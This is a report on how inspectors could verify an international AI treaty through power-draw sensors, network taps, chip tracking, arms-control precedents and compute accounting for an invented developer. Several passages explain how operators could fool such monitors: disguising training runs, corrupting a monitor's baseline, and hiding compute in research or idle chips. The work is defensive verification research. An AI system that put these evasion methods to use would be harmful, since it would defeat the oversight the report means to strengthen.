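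Much of the design deals with mistrust on both sides. An optical splitter, which divides a beam of light without any processor, would let the operator see everything the inspectors received. The device would also scramble the timing of messages and overwrite their spare fields to keep the operator from hiding information there. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could develop a demonstration device in a few months. The taps would make it hard to send the results of a forbidden training run out by cable, but they would not stop the run itself. Guards or cameras would still have to stop anyone from carrying the weights out on a hard drive.

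Power sensors could show what the chips are doing. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), researchers made 930 five-second recordings of the power drawn by one NVIDIA H200 chip as it ran 17 open-weight models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their software distinguished training, answering requests and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy on models that were new to it. It recognized training mainly by the moment when the chip updates the weights. When the researchers tried to disguise training, one method cut detection to between 48 and 88 percent. An additional rule restored it to at least 98 percent, but inspectors may not always know which disguise to prepare for.

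*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests a monitor that learns only what the permitted work looks like and flags anything else, so inspectors need no examples of cheating. In tests on one chip, it flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five different ways. Running continuously, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary requests, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

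That is a good result for one chip, but if the same rate held for each of 10,000 chips, inspectors would receive more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. The rate is unreliable because it is based on a single alarm, but even a rate 100 times lower would produce 11 an hour. Inspectors would probably have to act only when many chips raised alarms together, as would happen during a large training run.

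Another weakness is that inspectors have to record permitted work on the operator's chips. When Kimpson added 18 windows of training to the 340 windows that set the alarm's threshold, the monitor completely missed one kind of hidden training and raised no extra alarms to warn the inspectors. Running known training as a test exposes some faults of this kind, but it did not expose this one. Inspectors would therefore need to control what the chips do during the recording.

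Power readings are less useful for measuring how much computing was done. The energy a calculation uses depends on the format of the numbers, their values and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. A cheating operator could do the declared work as efficiently as possible and use the saved electricity for hidden work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work a perfect power meter could fail to rule out. On NVIDIA A100 chips, the worst case was 116 percent of the machine's capacity. The figure can exceed 100 percent because hidden work may use a number format that the chip processes faster than the declared format.

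The worst case assumes that every condition favors the cheat. A schedule designed to use the same energy as honest work hid at least 41 percent. If inspectors could also re-run the declared work, and the rules restricted how the operator ran its chips, the most an operator could hide fell to 5.9 percent. In the earlier example of a data center with 10,000 chips, which supply 87.6 million chip-hours a year, 41 percent is about 36 million chip-hours, enough to hide a forbidden run of 20 million. At 5.9 percent, the operator could hide only about 5 million. Power meters would therefore be most useful combined with re-running.

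### Finding undeclared sites

Taps and sensors work only where inspectors can install them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviewed the prospects for finding chips elsewhere. The research organization Epoch AI used permits, company documents and satellite images to identify data centers that hold about 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them, but ownership does not show where the chips are. Epoch AI looked only for large sites, so governments with intelligence agencies could presumably find more.

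Satellites can reliably find data centers that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 NVIDIA H100 chips. Cooling equipment is the main clue. Smaller sites are harder to tell from ordinary buildings, and there are many more candidates to examine. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if developers learn to train dangerous models with fewer chips, finding hidden sites will be the first part of verification to become unworkable.

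They are more optimistic about tracking new chips, because only a few companies make the most advanced chips and the memory for them. If inspectors followed every new chip from the factory to a declared data center, they would have to search only for chips made before the treaty. Scher and Thiergart also prefer tracking chips to hunting for secret buildings, and point out that inspectors could start immediately by visiting declared data centers, counting the chips and installing cameras.

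Arms control provides a precedent for monitoring chip factories. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, 30 American inspectors lived beside the Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk for 13 years and watched every truck that left, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues recount. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. A chip is much easier to smuggle than a missile, so inspectors at a chip factory would need to watch the gate and also check serial numbers against production records.

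People may be the best source on hidden projects. Baker and colleagues treat whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence as three separate layers of verification, and think whistleblower programs could start with little preparation. How well these programs would work depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. A secret run at a large company might involve hundreds of engineers, some of whom would object, while a run by a small military team chosen for its loyalty would be much harder to learn about.

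The IAEA compares what a government reports with what inspectors find and with other information, including news, scientific papers and data from other governments (Krawec, 2026, *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*). Software adds new public material to a database twice a day, and analysts confirm or discard each item. Krawec proposes a similar public database for AI, covering model releases, research papers and shipments of hardware. Independent researchers could build it without permission from any government or company. It could show inspectors where to look, though it would not prove a violation by itself.

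### Settling a mismatch

New START's inspectors could resolve some problems on the spot. If they found a missile in a launcher declared empty, they had the right to count its warheads too. If they could not identify an object, the hosts had to explain what it was and, if doubt remained, photograph it. Both sides kept a copy of the photograph with the report.

Anything still unresolved could go to the Bilateral Consultative Commission. Either government could call a session, and the other had 15 days to reply. The commission's work was confidential, so a government could correct an error without public embarrassment. But the commission consisted only of the two governments and had no neutral judge, so if they disagreed, as they did over the converted launchers, the dispute continued.

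The Chemical Weapons Convention offers more options. Under Article IX, a government that doubts another member's compliance can ask it for an explanation, which is due within ten days. The government can also ask the OPCW's Executive Council, which represents 41 member governments, to obtain one. If the answers remain unsatisfactory, the OPCW can set up a group of experts to examine the matter.

The strongest measure is a challenge inspection. Any member can demand that OPCW inspectors visit any place on another member's territory, declared or not. The accused government has no right to refuse. The Executive Council can block the inspection only if three-quarters of all its members, at least 31 governments, vote against it within 12 hours. The host may hide secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, but it must then make every reasonable effort to answer the suspicion in another way.

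No government has requested a challenge inspection in the 29 years since the convention took effect. A government requesting one would have to accuse another in public, might reveal how it got its information, and would look foolish if inspectors found nothing. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that governments tend not to request such inspections of suspected countries that a great power backs. Even Assad's Syria, which Russia backed, never faced one.

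The slower steps would be a particular problem for AI because a developer can delete weights in minutes. A treaty would therefore need an immediate freeze on deleting files and logs, similar to New START's one-hour rule. Daley (2026) adds in *Proving the Negative* that a system that detects a forbidden run only after somebody has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning." Daley recommends checks during training, a fast challenge procedure, and consequences that escalate from extra inspections to the loss of market access.

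### Who decides when to act

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a monitoring network that would collect data on electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing. An unusual pattern would automatically trigger an inspection. A treaty might specify, for example, that inspectors visit any data center whose unexplained chip time exceeds 10 percent for two months in a row. No government would have to make an accusation, and the inspected party would find it harder to dismiss the visit as a political attack.

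The Uppsala verification scores give this idea some support. Wan and colleagues scored six features, giving the most weight to the number of verification methods and the depth of inspectors' access (2.0 each), followed by whether inspections start automatically and coverage of a weapon's life cycle (1.5 each). The independence of the inspectors and provisions on national technical means counted for less.

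| Agreement | Parties | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| START I | United States and Soviet Union, later Russia and other successor states | 58.69 |
| New START | United States and Russia | 56.84 |
| Treaty on intermediate-range missiles | United States and Soviet Union | 53.74 |
| 2015 nuclear deal with Iran | Iran and several other powers | 48.82 |
| Open Skies Treaty | More than 30 countries | 36.47 |
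| Biological Weapons Convention | Most countries | 18.82 |
| Antarctic Treaty | Dozens of countries | 17.35 |

Wan and colleagues found that agreements among many countries had weaker verification even when the weapons were equally dangerous. Open Skies, which let members fly unarmed observation planes over each other's territory, is a partial exception. Wan and colleagues attribute its fairly high verification score to automatic triggers and deep access, so a treaty with many members can include both. On average, agreements on high-risk weapons scored only 13.97 points higher than those on low-risk weapons.

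The scores describe an agreement's provisions, not how well it worked. New START ranks second even though its inspections stopped six years before it expired, and the United States abandoned the Iran deal in 2018. The highest scores come mainly from agreements between Washington and Moscow. With so few examples, nobody can tell whether strong verification depended on having only two parties or on the particular relationship between those two rivals. Users of the team's online tool can adjust the weights and see how the ranking changes.

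The number of parties also affects who would operate an automatic trigger. In the Uppsala data, 95 percent of the inspection arrangements in two-party treaties used the parties' own inspectors. Treaties with many members used an international institution about ten times as often as two-party treaties did. These institutions also relied on remote monitoring eight or nine times as often as inspectors sent by the parties did. An AI treaty with many members would therefore have good precedents for an independent body that reacts to sensor data. A deal between the United States and China would have fewer, and each government would probably want to interpret the data itself.

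Daley's history of the nuclear test ban suggests that automatic triggers can't remove politics from verification. In early 1963, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to check for secret underground tests, and the United States asked for seven. Scientists could say how often they would confuse a test with an earthquake, but each government had to decide how much of that uncertainty to accept. They did not agree, and the treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

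A 10 percent limit on unexplained chip time would rest on the same judgment. Inspectors would make more pointless visits and see more commercial secrets if the limit were 5 percent, and would miss larger violations if it were 20 percent. Engineers could estimate both effects but could not say which matters more. An automatic trigger lets governments settle that question before anyone knows whom it will affect. The treaty would still depend on the host admitting inspectors, which Russia stopped doing under New START.

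Daley also warns that verification problems can reinforce each other. A government that fears spying restricts inspectors' access. This makes the other side more doubtful, so it demands more access, which increases the fear of spying. Better AI tools could make this worse, because they can extract more secrets from the same data. Daley's main remedy is to test the methods jointly before negotiating positions harden. For the nuclear test ban, an international group of scientists spent two decades on such work, and the 1996 treaty incorporated some of their ideas. For AI, Daley wants much shorter rounds in which companies, government agencies and independent scientists measure what each method detects, what it reveals and how quickly it gives a warning.

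## A worked example of one developer's declarations over a year

Real developers keep most of the relevant figures secret, so this example uses an invented company, Larkfield, that has to report under an AI treaty. Every figure about Larkfield is an assumption. In one year, it:

- trains 4 new base models (the raw models that come out of large pre-training runs), with 6 × 10²⁵ operations for each
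- makes 60 releases and stores each in 3 numerical formats, which use different amounts of memory per weight
- saves 10 checkpoints a day
- runs 1,000 endpoints, the addresses to which customers' and employees' software sends requests
- operates 200,000 chips, each doing 10¹⁵ useful operations per second in training

At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, the chips would cost about $5.3 billion a year. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You (2026) puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at close to $40 billion a year, so Larkfield is a large company but well behind the leaders.

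### One entry and one update

The table shows Larkfield's entry for one release in its first declaration, and the update it sends in June after training that release further.

| Field | First declaration, 1 January | Update, 14 June |
|---|---|---|
| Entry code | LF-0031 | LF-0058 |
| Release | Larkfield 3.0 | Larkfield 3.1 |
| Parent entry | LF-0030 (base model 3) | LF-0031 |
| Format | 16 bits per weight | 16 bits per weight |
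| Root hash, shortened | 9c41…e07b | 52fa…18d3 |
| Training compute so far, including ancestors | 6.0 × 10²⁵ operations | 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations |
| Kind of change | None | Further training on programming tasks |
| First ordinary use | 3 November | 11 June |
| Sites that may hold the weights | A, C | A, C, D |

Only the parent field connects the two entries. Larkfield's 8-bit and 4-bit copies have their own entries, which name the 16-bit version as their parent.

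An inspector could also check the compute field against a log of the developer's chip use. The extra training took 0.6 × 10²⁵ operations, or about 1.7 million chip-hours at the assumed speed. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies log every job on their chips. For a research job, the log would record the owner, the type of chip, the time window, the chip-hours, the code and the data. The inspector could look for a job of about 1.7 million chip-hours in the weeks before 11 June. If the log showed only 300,000, either the log or the declaration would be wrong.

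### Counting the messages

New START's parties together averaged about 2,150 notifications a year in the treaty's first decade, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The number Larkfield sends depends on which events require a notification.

| Trigger | Messages a year | Compared with New START | What inspectors would not learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every checkpoint | 10 × 365 = 3,650 | 1.7 times as many | Which versions people use, and any change made without new weights |
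| Every release in every format | 60 × 3 = 180 | About one-twelfth | Models that only employees use, and changes to instructions or tools |
| Every base model | 4 | About one in 540 | Everything the company does to a model after pre-training |

New START's total covered the strategic forces of two countries, while Larkfield is one company. Ten companies of its size would send 36,500 checkpoint messages a year, or 100 a day. If they reported releases and formats instead, they would send 1,800 a year, slightly fewer than New START's parties did.

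Reporting only base models would be easy, but it would miss much of what makes a model more capable. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) publishes Anthropic's figures for pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before the later training that turns it into an assistant. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capabilities index. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 also had almost the same loss and scored 127, 142.5 and 149. A register of base models might have listed each group as a single item.

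If the treaty covered only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law, Larkfield would not have to send any of the four messages, because each of its base models used 6 × 10²⁵.

A better compromise would be one message per release, listing the hashes of all three formats, plus one per base model. If internal use counts as a release and checkpoints stay in Larkfield's private log, that comes to 64 messages a year.

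### Testing the endpoints

Suppose 10 of the 1,000 endpoints serve a model that Larkfield has not declared. If inspectors test 100 endpoints at random, they have about a 65 percent chance of testing at least one of the ten. If they test 300, the chance is about 97 percent. Inspectors could also test a new random sample of 100 each quarter. If the ten endpoints kept serving the undeclared model all year, the chance would reach nearly 99 percent by December.

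These figures are correct only if a test always recognizes an undeclared model. At the 77 percent detection rate of the early test described above, the chance of catching Larkfield with 100 tests would fall from 65 to about 55 percent.

Tests can also flag an honest company by mistake. If one test in 100 gave a false alarm, testing 300 honest endpoints would produce about three false alarms. Inspectors would therefore repeat any test that raised an alarm. If the two results were independent, only one honest endpoint in 10,000 would fail both tests.

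Larkfield could hide the undeclared model better by putting it on a single endpoint. The chance of finding it with 100 random tests would then be only 10 percent, even if that endpoint handled a large share of the company's traffic. Inspectors could respond by choosing endpoints in proportion to the chip time they use. If one endpoint used 5 percent of the chip time, the chance of picking it at least once in 100 tries would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99 percent. But inspectors would probably miss the undeclared model if it served only a few researchers and used very little chip time.

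### Balancing 1.75 billion chip-hours

Anthropic has described compute as "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process", as Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, reports. Larkfield's 200,000 chips can supply 1.752 billion chip-hours in a year. Suppose the company accounts for 98 percent of them:

| Use | Share | Chip-hours |
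|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 41% | 718 million |
| Training and research | 50% | 876 million |
| Idle: spares, repairs and new racks | 7% | 123 million |
| Unexplained | 2% | 35 million |

A training run of 10²⁶ operations needs 10¹¹ chip-seconds at the assumed speed, or about 28 million chip-hours. That is 1.6 percent of the year's supply, so a 2 percent error could hide one such run.

Two percent is also optimistic. Dean and Larsen think extra auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 percent when a company has strong reasons to cheat. Six percent of Larkfield's supply is 105 million chip-hours, enough for three such runs.

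The result depends heavily on the assumed chip speed. NVIDIA says 40,000 of its new Rubin chips have a combined peak of 160 × 10¹⁸ operations per second in a common 16-bit format, or 4 × 10¹⁵ per chip. In 8-bit formats, the peak is 17.5 × 10¹⁵ per chip. The assumed speed is a quarter of Rubin's 16-bit peak and about 6 percent of its 8-bit peak.

Chips do not reach their peak speed in real training, so measured performance is a better guide. NVIDIA (2026) found that Rubin trained seven test models 1.4 to 2 times as fast per chip as its previous generation. If Rubin sustained half of its 16-bit peak, or 2 × 10¹⁵, the older chips would manage between 1 × 10¹⁵ and 1.4 × 10¹⁵. The assumption therefore suits a company whose chips are mostly one generation old. Newer chips would make Larkfield's unexplained 35 million hours more useful to a cheat:

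| Useful operations per second per chip | Chip-hours for a run of 10²⁶ operations | Complete runs that fit in the 2 percent gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10¹⁵, as assumed | 28 million | 1 |
| 2 × 10¹⁵, half of Rubin's 16-bit peak | 14 million | 2 |
| 5 × 10¹⁵, under a third of Rubin's 8-bit peak | 5.6 million | 6 |

Anthropic announced on 4 December 2026 that it had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, adds that the figure includes the training after the base model, and calls it "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying compute. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov notes that the statement covers only most of the models, so Anthropic's strongest may have used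 more.

The arithmetic supports backslashN's worry. In June 2026 Anthropic began to recommend regulating large developers' models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish has said that a threshold of 10²⁶ could miss capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). A training run of 10²⁵ operations would take Larkfield 2.8 million chip-hours, or 0.16 percent of its yearly supply, so the 2 percent gap could hide 12 such runs.

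A secret program would need more than the chips for one run, however. It would also need chips for experiments, generating data and testing, as well as its own staff. But Larkfield could do much of that work openly as declared research and hide only the final run.

### The changes that would tighten the regime most

Larkfield's declared figures would still add up if it had another 10,000 chips in an undeclared building. Those chips could supply 88 million chip-hours a year, enough for three runs of 10²⁶ operations. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that auditors need to rule out hidden compute even under rules that do not mention compute, such as a required delay before a company uses a new model internally. Otherwise, the company could use hidden chips to break the rule. Inspectors should therefore count Larkfield's chips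 independently before they check its balance.

They should then examine the declared research, which could hide far more cheating than the unexplained time. Larkfield's four base models took about 67 million chip-hours in total. That leaves 809 million chip-hours of other training and research, enough for 29 forbidden runs labelled as something else.

Inspectors could pick hours at random from the research log and examine the jobs that were running. A disguised run of 10²⁶ operations would take up 3.2 percent of all research time, so 100 picks would have a 96 percent chance of landing on it at least once. For a run of 10²⁵ operations, the chance would be 27 percent, and inspectors would need about 500 picks to reach 80 percent. Splitting the run into small jobs would not lower these chances, but each piece would be harder to recognize. Inspectors would have to read the code and repeat part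 of the work.

Larkfield should also report its balance every month. A secret run of 10²⁶ operations on 20,000 chips would take 58 days and leave only 1.6 percent of chip time missing from a yearly balance, but nearly 10 percent missing from two successive monthly balances. To keep every month's gap below 2 percent, Larkfield could use at most 4,000 chips, and the run would take more than nine months. Honest errors should sometimes overstate use and sometimes understate it, so nine months of missing time would look suspicious. Dean and Larsen suggest publishing the figures every two weeks. But 4,000 chips could complete a run of 10²⁵ operations in 29 days, so frequent reporting would not be enough to catch smaller runs.

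Inspectors would also need proof that the chips declared idle are not in use. The 7 percent that Larkfield declared idle comes to 14,000 chips, which could finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in 83 days. This is one of the easier claims to check, because a busy chip draws much more power than an idle one. Inspectors could meter the racks' power use or seal the racks that Larkfield did not expect to use.

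The treaty should also count each type of chip separately. In NVIDIA's tests, Rubin trained the large model DeepSeek-V3 twice as fast as the older chip, but was only 1.4 times as fast at reinforcement learning, a later stage of training. If the treaty counted every Rubin hour as 1.4 hours on the older chip, Larkfield could do about 43 percent more pre-training on its Rubin chips than the converted figures showed.

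Larkfield could also reserve 82,000 chips, or 41 percent of its total, for serving customers. Any training on those chips would then be a violation, and inspectors could re-run samples of the answers to check that they came from declared models. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against relying only on this method. It suits a complete pause in training, while checking the training itself is harder but would allow some training to continue. Larkfield's research chips would still need those harder checks.

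All these changes depend on letting outsiders see the company's logs. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to give evaluators from several independent organizations access to internal systems and data comparable to what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have. That access would be enough for most of the checks on Larkfield. A treaty would have to give similar access to people the company had not chosen, some of them probably from a rival country.
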